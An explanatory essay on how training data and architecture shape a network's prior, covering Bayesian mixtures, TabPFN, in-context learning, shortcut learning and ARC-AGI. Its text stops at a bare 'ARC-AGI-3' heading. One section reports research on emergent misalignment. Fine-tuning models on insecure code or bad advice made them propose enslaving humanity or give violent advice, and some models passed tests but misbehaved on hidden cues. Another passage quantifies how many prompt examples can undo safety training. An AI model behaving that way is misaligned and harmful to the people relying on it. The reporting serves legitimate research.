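A network's architecture and initial weights give it an initial prior, which training data can replace with another. If a network is trained to minimise log loss on sequences from many tasks, its optimal predictions are those of a Bayesian whose prior is the mix of tasks in the training data. Engineers now use this result to design priors by generating suitable synthetic data. It is much less clear whether this result also describes language models, since nobody designed their training text as a prior.

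### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Suppose chance picks a task ν with probability w_ν, and the task then generates a sequence x. The learner sees x but not the task that produced it. Across the training data, x turns up with probability

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν × ν(x)

which is a mixture like Solomonoff's, except that the weights are now the tasks' shares of the training data. If a predictor ρ gives x the probability ρ(x), its average log loss over whole sequences is

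Σ ξ(x) log 1/ρ(x) = Σ ξ(x) log 1/ξ(x) + Σ ξ(x) log [ ξ(x) / ρ(x) ]

The first sum on the right does not depend on the predictor. The second is the divergence of ρ from ξ, which is never negative and equals zero only when ρ and ξ are the same. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible loss. It predicts the next symbol by averaging the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability given the sequence so far. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues credit this result to Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

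A network can acquire a prior from its training data without anyone programming Bayes' rule. Suppose each training sequence consists of two tosses of a new coin, and each coin's rate of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Then 1/3 of the sequences are two heads, 1/3 are two tails, and 1/6 are each mixed order. Of the sequences that start with heads, 2/3 continue with heads. A network that learns this frequency will give heads a probability of 2/3 after seeing one head, as the open learner did with its Beta(1,1) prior.

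Training on different coins would produce a different learner. If half of the coins land heads 30 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent, the probability of a second head after one head is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the ideal predictor's estimate never goes above 0.7, no matter how many heads come up. If the rates come from a Beta(50,2) distribution, training produces the stubborn learner. In each case the weights stay fixed after training, and the network adapts to a new coin only through the tosses in its input, which is called in-context learning.

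### Nearly optimal is not always good enough

Real networks never reach the minimum exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much harm a small shortfall can do. Let η be the shortfall, measured in bits of average loss per sequence. For a task with prior weight w, they prove that the network's total squared prediction error is at most about

1.1 × ( log 1/w + η/w )

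The ideal predictor has only the first term, log 1/w, which is about 20 bits for a task that makes up one in a million training sequences. For a predictor with a shortfall η of 0.01 bits, the second term, η/w, adds 10,000 bits for the same task.

The second term is large because training hardly penalises mistakes on rare inputs. Suppose only one training sequence in a million begins with a certain opening, and after that opening the network predicts the next 10,000 symbols by tossing a coin. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But in a task that always begins this way, the network guesses all 10,000 symbols every time. Li and Teng show that for a universal mixture, infinitely many computable tasks allow failures of about this size.

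However, the extra error averaged over tasks in their training proportions is only of order η, so a test that draws tasks in those proportions would hardly show the failure. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the bound is of order log C + Cη. This gives engineers a reason to add data for rare but important tasks. Raising a task's share from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces η/w in the example from 10,000 to 10. The theorem describes the worst possible network with a given loss, though, and an actual network with that loss may do much better.

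### Invented tables

TabPFN, the most widely used system of this kind, predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease, given age, weight and test results. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes it as a "prior-data fitted network", a type that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced. TabPFN trains on artificial tables from structural causal models, in which some columns cause others. For instance, one column might be a noisy sum of two others, and the value to be predicted might depend on whether that sum passes a threshold.

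During training the network sees some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the remaining rows. A user later supplies a real table in the same form and gets predictions without any change to the weights. The range of artificial tables is the prior, and the user's labelled rows are the evidence. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the growth of the model family:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
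|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

For decades, gradient-boosted trees, which learn each table from scratch, were the standard method for tables. The main benchmark is now TabArena, whose creators chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN-3.5, reports that the model's best version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena. By the company's own figures, it wins 96 per cent of comparisons with the strongest method that isn't a pretrained table model, but only 57 per cent with its closest pretrained rival.

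Earlier versions of TabPFN did worse when the rows to predict differed systematically from the labelled ones, for example because they came from another hospital or a later year. Prior Labs responded partly by changing the prior, adding artificial tables whose test rows come from a different group. On a harder benchmark, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these ensembles on grouped and time-ordered datasets of up to 100,000 rows. The new release also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new prior.

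### A prior for language in the starting weights

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. The Bayesian model describes formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". It builds these rules from a small set of operations and gives higher prior probability to rules that use fewer of them.

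Their network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In each training episode, they drew a language from the Bayesian model, trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many episodes, the original weights were a good starting point for learning any such language. Unlike TabPFN, this network still changes its weights to learn a new task, so its expectations are encoded in its initial weights.

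McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages that they had left out of the episodes. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well, while the specially prepared network came close to the Bayesian learner. The prepared network was also faster, taking at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. This speed let them train it on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, which was far too much for the Bayesian learner. From this text, the prepared network learned some features of syntax, such as recursion, better than an ordinary network did.

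In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues deny that the network received a Bayesian prior. They argue that a prior keeps influencing what a learner concludes, whereas favourable starting weights are just one initial guess. The original experiments limited training on each new language to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it began to overfit, most clearly on languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

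They also tested strings of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian learner had found the exact rule. An LSTM can represent that rule, so the network's failure beyond 38 As is not due to its support.

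This evidence counts strongly against the claim that the network acquired the Bayesian model's prior, but less strongly against the claim that it acquired a useful inductive bias. After only ten examples, with at most four As, the network counted correctly up to 51, which it could hardly have learned from those examples alone.

### Random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues used the widest source of tasks they could, random computer programs. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is a valid program, and trained networks to predict the programs' output. If the programs could be arbitrarily long and run forever, the ideal predictor would be Solomonoff's. But they stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols, so the ideal predictor was a computable approximation of Solomonoff's.

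The method was checked on a simpler family of sources, where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones and a known algorithm computes the Bayesian answer. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched that algorithm. Nobody can compute the ideal answer for random programs, so there the networks were compared with a loose limit based on each program's length. All of them did better than this limit, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

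Most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that sampling instructions unevenly could raise the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. The prior stays universal, as it does when a biased coin generates the programs. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a generator network learns which programs to sample, and a learner network trains to predict their output. The generator earns a reward when its program would push the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Programs the learner has already mastered hardly push the weights, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so neither earns much reward. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything and teach the learner nothing.

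They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily as training continued. A learner trained on a fixed distribution over the same programs improved much more slowly. None of 164 million programs from the fixed distribution produced the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence, while the generator found both within 512 rounds. Both priors give some weight to every finite program, so the difference must come from how they distribute that weight.

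Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code and worse for images and sound, as one would expect from a narrower prior. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that many sources share, such as copying and nesting, from facts about one particular world, which no amount of computation can supply. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Natural data had a small influence, because the researchers chose some training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model searches for programs whose output best prepares a new network for later tasks.

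### What synthetic data cannot supply

Ebtekar and colleagues object that training data alone cannot determine behaviour on unseen inputs, and their objection applies to random programs too. The derivation of Bayesian prediction assumes the learner minimises its average loss over all the sequences that the tasks could generate, but a real learner has only a sample. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on batches of 128 sequences for 500,000 steps, or 64 million sequences at most. With 17 possible symbols and 256 positions, about 10^315 sequences are possible.

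A predictor achieves the lowest possible loss on a sample by memorising it, which means giving each training sequence the probability with which it occurred and all other sequences zero. A network that predicts sensibly after an opening it has never seen must therefore be doing something that minimising this loss did not require. The experiments show directly that architecture influences how a network generalises. Transformers and LSTMs were trained on the same type of data and tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. The transformers failed to carry over what they had learned, and the LSTMs did better.

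A learner could address this problem by treating the distribution of tasks as unknown too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that starts with a prior over distributions of programs and updates it as samples arrive. But that prior also has to be chosen, and the method, like Solomonoff's original, is incomputable.

Synthetic data still matters despite this objection, because networks with the same architecture became very different learners when trained on the fixed and evolving program distributions. Data and architecture both contribute to the final prior, so an engineer who controls only one cannot be sure what the network will predict on unfamiliar inputs.

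### In-context learning in models trained on text

Text does not come with labelled tasks, but each document has a subject, a style and a format that its sentences share. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model learns to infer these hidden properties, because doing so helps it predict the rest of a document. A prompt with several examples of a task then works as a short document whose hidden topic is the task. In symbols, with sums over topics,

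P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | topic, prompt) × P(topic | prompt)

Suppose a task has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each example is ten times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. Three examples bring the odds to about even, and five bring them to about 100 to 1. On this account, a few examples are enough because the model already learned the task during training, and the examples only have to identify which task it is.

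Real text rarely jumps from one unrelated case to the next, as a list of examples in a prompt does. Xie and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model of text, that the examples' shared topic can still be inferred if each example provides more information about it than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents with hidden topics. Both learned from examples in the prompt, but networks trained on documents that all shared one topic did not.

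Evidence from real models is partly consistent with recognition. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. Examples can therefore help by indicating the kind of task, even when they contain no information about the right answers. But recognition cannot explain how a model learns a task that was absent from its training data.

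Allan Raventós and colleagues studied such cases in 2023 using linear regression, in which a hidden list of numbers determines how inputs relate to outputs. They trained transformers on a fixed pool of these tasks. A Bayesian whose prior is the training data would consider only the tasks in the pool. When the pool was small, the transformers behaved like this Bayesian and failed on new tasks. With a large enough pool, on the order of 10,000 tasks in their main experiments, they behaved as if any list of numbers were possible and solved new tasks nearly as well as the best method.

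A network trained on sequences of flips from two coins should expect every later coin to be one of those two. If it trains on 100,000 coins with different rates of heads, the exact Bayesian answer is still a mixture of those 100,000 rates, but "any rate is possible" is a much simpler rule and predicts almost as well. A network with a simplicity bias may learn that rule instead, and its prior would then include rates that none of the training coins had.

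In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues built this trade-off into a model of training. They treated the network as dividing its weight between a strategy that memorises the pool and one that generalises, according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is. The model closely predicted the outputs of small transformers at different stages of training. It also implies that the network may be roughly Bayesian even when it departs from the prior in its data, once the prior includes a preference for simple strategies. Adding that preference makes the Bayesian account more accurate but harder to refute, because researchers have to choose the strategies and the measure of complexity.

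### Do language models update as Bayesians do?

A test of Bayesian updating would ideally not require knowledge of the model's prior. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found one in 2024. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect its own opinion to move in a particular direction. The open learner predicts heads with probability 2/3 after seeing one head. If the next toss is heads, its estimate rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, it falls to 1/2. The average, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is

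2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A model that also gives heads a probability of 2/3, but would move to 0.9 after heads and 1/2 after tails, violates it. Its expected next estimate is 0.77, which is higher than its current estimate even though it has no evidence yet for the increase. Falck and colleagues found violations of this kind when they had several language models continue sequences of data. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's should, and they concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

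That conclusion assumes that the model treats the order of the observations as carrying no information, as with tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who thought the coin might be changing, or that a person had made the sequence up, could fail the test without making an error. A language model has been trained on many sequences in which order matters. Its predictions always fit some prior over texts, so the test can rule out only the more specific, more useful hypothesis that the model treats such data as repeated draws from one unknown source.

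Leon Chlon and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the violation comes from how transformers represent position, which makes their answers depend on the order of the examples. In their account, the predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over many orders. But a user who asks only once gets the answer for one order.

Other experiments compare a model's answers with a particular Bayesian calculation. In 2025 Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave language models series of coin tosses. The models began with a biased estimate of how often coins land heads, but then updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, so most of their error came from the prior. In the same year Linlu Qiu and colleagues found weaker updating on a harder task, in which a model recommends flights and has to infer a user's preferences from earlier choices. The models improved little after the first round, while a Bayesian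 program kept improving. Training the models to imitate the Bayesian program's answers made them better at this task and related ones, which shows that the failure was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

Late in 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra trained small transformers on artificial problems whose exact posterior is known. The transformers reproduced the posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit. This is good evidence that transformers can do Bayesian updating when their training requires it, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary text requires it.

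Aryaman Arora and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 and looked at how performance changes with the number of examples. Suppose a model has a prior probability p_m for task m, and that task gives a typical example the probability q_m. After n examples, their Bayesian scaling law gives the next example an expected probability of

Σ p_m × q_m^(Kn+1) / Σ p_m × q_m^(Kn)

with both sums over tasks. K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. An exact Bayesian has K = 1, and a model with K = 0.5 needs twice as many examples to reach the same posterior.

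Suppose safety training has reduced the prior probability of some unwanted behaviour to one in a million, and each example of it in a prompt is ten times as probable under that behaviour as under normal conduct. Under the law, six examples would bring the odds back to about even if K is 1, and twelve would if K is 0.5. Arora and colleagues report that the law predicted when long prompts would bring back behaviours that training had suppressed. But overall it fit the data only about as well as existing curves with no Bayesian interpretation, so the fit alone isn't evidence that the models contain a prior and update it.

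These results suggest that language models often move towards the right answer at roughly the rate a Bayesian would, especially on simple problems, but that their updates depend on the order and form of the evidence in ways that no simple prior explains. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems may behave differently.

### Measuring a model's prior

Asking a model directly what it expects may produce only a conventional answer. Psychologists developed an indirect method for people, called iterated learning. A participant sees some data and makes a guess, then the experimenter generates new data from that guess and shows only the new data to the next participant. Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that if everyone shares a prior, updates by Bayes' rule and guesses by drawing at random from the posterior, the guesses eventually follow the prior, whatever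 data the first participant saw.

The stubborn learner shows why. Suppose it sees 3 heads in 10 tosses. Its guesses at the rate average 0.85, so the next round of ten tosses has 8.5 heads on average. The guesses after that average 0.94, close to the prior mean of 0.96. Each round shrinks the influence of the original data by a factor of

n / (a + b + n)

which is 10/62 here. For the open learner it is 10/12, so about 12 rounds are needed to shrink that influence to a ninth.

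In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to GPT-4, starting a new prompt for each round. They measured its expectations about causes, proportions and everyday quantities, and found that these resembled the priors of human participants. However, the method assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule, which is in doubt. The chain can exaggerate the prior if the model gives its most probable guess instead of a random draw. If the model does not update by Bayes' rule at all, the theorem cannot be used to interpret the results.

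In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed an inductive-bias probe, which tests whether a pretrained model prefers explanations based on a particular description of the world. The probe does not require Bayesian updating. They create many small datasets in which the answers depend only on that description, briefly train a copy of the model on each, and examine its answers to new inputs. If the model has the right bias, it gives similar answers to inputs that the description treats as the same, and can give different answers to inputs it treats as different.

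They applied this to a transformer that they had trained to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the paths very accurately. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had based its predictions on this law, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to work out others. When Vafa and colleagues trained it on such examples, its predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas matching the predictions found a different, physically meaningless law for each sample of solar systems.

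This is probably because the training task didn't require forces. An orbit is a regular curve, and a model can continue it from earlier positions without calculating the force that keeps the planet on it. Models that use Newton's law and models that extend curves have almost the same loss on this data, so training does little to select for Newton's law. The probe can't completely rule out that the network represents forces somewhere brief training doesn't reach, but such a representation wouldn't help with a new task either.

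Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on the board game Othello. The models tended to treat different positions as the same if they allowed the same legal next moves. Predicting the next legal move did not require distinguishing between such positions.

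## What goes wrong when data are scarce

A learner can miss a rule that its task requires because it has seen too few examples, and more examples of the same kind would help it. The transformer trained on planetary orbits had plenty of data and still did not learn Newton's law. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because it could predict the orbits without the law.

### Paying for a rule

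The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of photographs they already have. The sender can describe a rule and then correct the labels it gets wrong, so that

total cost = bits for the rule + bits for its errors

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose the task is to sort birds into water birds and land birds. The shortcut "water in the background means a water bird" takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time. An exact rule about beaks, feet and feathers takes 500 bits. Correcting the shortcut with an efficient code costs, per photograph,

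0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits

The sender could also skip the rule and list the labels at one bit each. The table gives the total cost in bits.

| Photographs | List of labels | Shortcut | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,710 | 500 |

With 20 photographs, memorising the labels gives the shortest total description. With 100, the shortcut gives the shortest, even counting the correction of its ten mistakes. The exact rule first gives the shortest description at 1,024 photographs, and by 10,000 its description is about a ninth as long as the shortcut's.

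Counting bits this way is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. A rule that takes L bits to describe has a prior weight of 2^−L, and the number of bits needed to encode its errors is minus the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood. With 100 photographs, the shortcut's total is 433 bits shorter than the exact rule's, so its posterior weight is 2^433 times as large. A Bayesian with this prior would be almost certain of the shortcut, even though the exact rule had made no mistakes.

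### When networks switch features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks behave like this ideal compressor. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost of rule p on N examples is

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the rule's length and D(p) is its average extra log loss per example compared with the truth. The cost of each rule is therefore a straight line that starts at L and rises with slope D. If rule 1 is shorter and rule 2 is more accurate, their lines cross at

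N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The switch comes later if the accurate rule is more complex, and sooner if the short rule makes more errors.

Nobody can compute the shortest description of what a network has learned, so Marty and colleagues estimated its length from how quickly the network learns. They trained networks on larger and larger samples and added up how far the loss on new examples exceeded its final level. If the loss starts at 1 bit and falls steadily to zero over 200 examples, the estimated length is 100 bits. To measure one feature at a time, they shuffled all the other features so that only that one predicted the label.

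This measure depends on the network's own architecture, initial weights and optimiser, so it avoids an arbitrary choice of language. It can predict which of several available features the network will use, but it doesn't explain why one feature is easier for the network than another.

In one experiment, networks were trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the answer in 75 per cent of pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, but those trained on more relied on shape.

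In another experiment, more data made the networks rely on a less dependable feature. The researchers changed 15 per cent of the labels, so shape was right only 85 per cent of the time. They also split the pictures into two equal groups in which the colours had opposite meanings. A strip of pixels at the edge of each picture held one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each group. A network that memorised all the patterns could tell which group a picture belonged to and then use its colour to predict the label every time. With a medium amount of data the networks relied on shape, but with more data they switched to using the patterns, which would not help with pictures that had unfamiliar patterns.

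Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a network from learning unreliable features. This is hard to use, because an engineer would need to know which features are unreliable to decide when to stop adding data. An engineer who knew that could usually remove those features instead.

Across all versions of the task, the predicted and measured switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed features gradually. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it assumes each rule uses a separate set of features. The networks also had only two hidden layers, because measuring complexity this way requires retraining from scratch many times.

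The theory also suggests why pretraining helps when data are scarce. If a network has already learned to recognise beaks and feet, the exact rule for the birds might need only 50 further bits instead of 500. The exact rule would then beat the shortcut at 64 photographs instead of 1,024.

### Shortcuts

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects more by texture than by shape. The networks classified a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. In 2020, Geirhos and other colleagues described many such failures as "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

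In the same year, Harshay Shah and colleagues linked shortcuts to simplicity bias, which begins in a network's architecture and initial weights. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough to determine the answer, but the networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the right answer could still be worked out from the vehicles.

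More pictures of the same kind would not have changed this, because neither rule made any errors on the training data and the learner would still have preferred the shorter one. More data helps a learner abandon a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails on that data.

Shah and colleagues blamed excessive simplicity bias for both poor results on unfamiliar data and weakness against adversarial attacks. But the CLIP models that Chang and colleagues later adjusted did better on unfamiliar images when this bias was stronger. One explanation, suggested by the digit experiments, is that a preference for simple features hurts when the reliable feature is more complex than the shortcut, as shape was more complex than colour, but helps when the reliable feature is simpler, as shape was simpler than the 100 patterns. Making networks prefer complex features would therefore help on some tasks and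 hurt on others.

In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between simple and complex features in advance. They trained a set of networks together and penalised them for relying on the same features, so some networks used features that ordinary training neglects. Some of these networks did better on unfamiliar data. However, someone still has to pick the right network, and the training data can't help with that when all the features predict the same labels.

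### Models that differ only in use

Networks systematically prefer shortcuts, but chance can also determine which rule a network learns. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests, but their scores varied more under unfamiliar conditions, such as on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

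Two copies of an eye-disease classifier could both be right on 95 per cent of photographs from familiar cameras, but on a new camera one could be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. A clinic using the new camera would then get three times as many errors from the second copy. It could not have found the better copy by testing both on photographs from the old cameras, even a million of them.

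Ordinary training keeps only one of the rules that fit the data, so a model's confidence may not reflect the alternatives. Engineers can partly compensate by training several copies and looking for inputs on which they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, combining several networks did little to reduce their reliance on the simplest feature.

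### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

A learner with few examples of everything needs more data. But even millions of examples may include none of some important case, and more data from the same source won't help if that source never produces that case.

Description length shows how these problems differ. Suppose a rule works except in one rare case, and adding the exception takes 200 bits. If the case makes up one in 10,000 examples, ignoring it lengthens the description of the data by about 0.0015 bits per example, so the exception is worth adding only after about 136,000 examples, of which about 14 show the rare case. If the case makes up one in 100 examples, about 2,500 are enough. If it never appears, ignoring it adds no length, so a learner that prefers short descriptions will never add the exception.

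A hundred photographs of water birds on land could therefore help the bird classifier more than ten thousand more photographs of water birds on water. Marty and colleagues similarly note that a network can need fewer examples before it stops relying on a shortcut if its training data come from more varied environments.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which often omits nearly every situation in which the model will be used. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

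According to a summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in control experiments the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. One possible explanation is that a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a security lesson but would not slip it into someone's program. Only slipping flawed code into a program is evidence that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give bad advice on other subjects.

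The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5 per cent subset of a harmful dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while another subset of the same size produced a rate of only 20 per cent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, with a total of 3,202 test items. For each dataset, they left out test items on the same subject as the training. They measured the change in each behaviour as

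shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a shift of 0.5. The table gives the average over all the datasets.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. The shifts were then close to zero, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused most of the change.

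The differences between models are less certain, because the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its shift may reflect worse performance rather than a change in its aims. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

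The original insecure-code result doesn't hold for every model. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, though discriminatory answers increased on the larger test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, only versions specialised for coding became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Training on bad advice has a more general effect.

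### Why the broad change wins

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain only harmful financial advice. The rules "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about money but good advice about everything else" both fit the data perfectly. The first is shorter, and the data contain no questions on other subjects that would provide evidence against it.

This argument is incomplete because the model already behaves well on other subjects. The narrow rule would leave that behaviour alone, which might make it the smaller change. Which rule requires the smaller change depends on how the model represents its existing behaviour, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

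The evidence so far favours the broad rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. In Zhang and Weckauff's own experiments with their colleagues, misalignment usually increased as models fitted the narrow data more closely. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule made the model's other answers substantially safer while teaching it the advice equally well. They tried only a few kinds of schedule on one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still be possible.

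The starting model also influences where the damage appears. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning, and from this they could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how safe the answers to different questions would be afterwards. The same fine-tuning data can therefore affect two models differently if their earlier training differed.

It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from learning something harmful and how much from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers from an online chemistry forum. The worst-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some. By contrast, Domingues and colleagues found near-zero shifts in their controls, so the effect of harmless fine-tuning may depend on the data and the test.

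Adding examples from other subjects may not fix the problem. Good answers to ordinary questions would be evidence against the rule "always give harmful advice", but not against the rule "give harmful advice when the prompt resembles the fine-tuning data". Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which some attempted fixes produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could mistake such a model for a safe one.

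### Measuring learning from a few examples

A good learner and one whose prior already contained the answer can get the same score on a test. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to tell them apart. A test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the median task has three example pairs, and the test taker gets two attempts.

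Three pairs cannot settle the rule without a prior, as the no-free-lunch results imply. Chollet therefore limited the tasks to "core knowledge", which children typically acquire before the age of four and all people share. In the version described by the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this covers four areas:

- objects last over time and can move, collide or hide one another
- shapes have symmetries, can rotate, and can contain holes or other shapes
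- things fall, keep moving and bounce
- some objects act in pursuit of goals

The tasks use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. If everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge, differences in score should mostly reflect how well they learn from the examples.

This works only if a developer can't give a system a prior that fits the test much better than ordinary core knowledge does. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes developers have done this for ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train a system on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of such puzzles, the system may need to learn little to solve a supposedly new task. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used the right ARC colour for each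 number although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colour code.

Scores on the second test rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed OpenAI's o3 at 53 per cent on the first test and 3 per cent on the second in May 2025. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on the second, at $13.62 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best system in a competition with tight computing limits reached only 24 per cent. Systems have become better at these puzzles, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning more from three examples and how much from a prior better suited to the puzzles.

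### ARC-AGI-3

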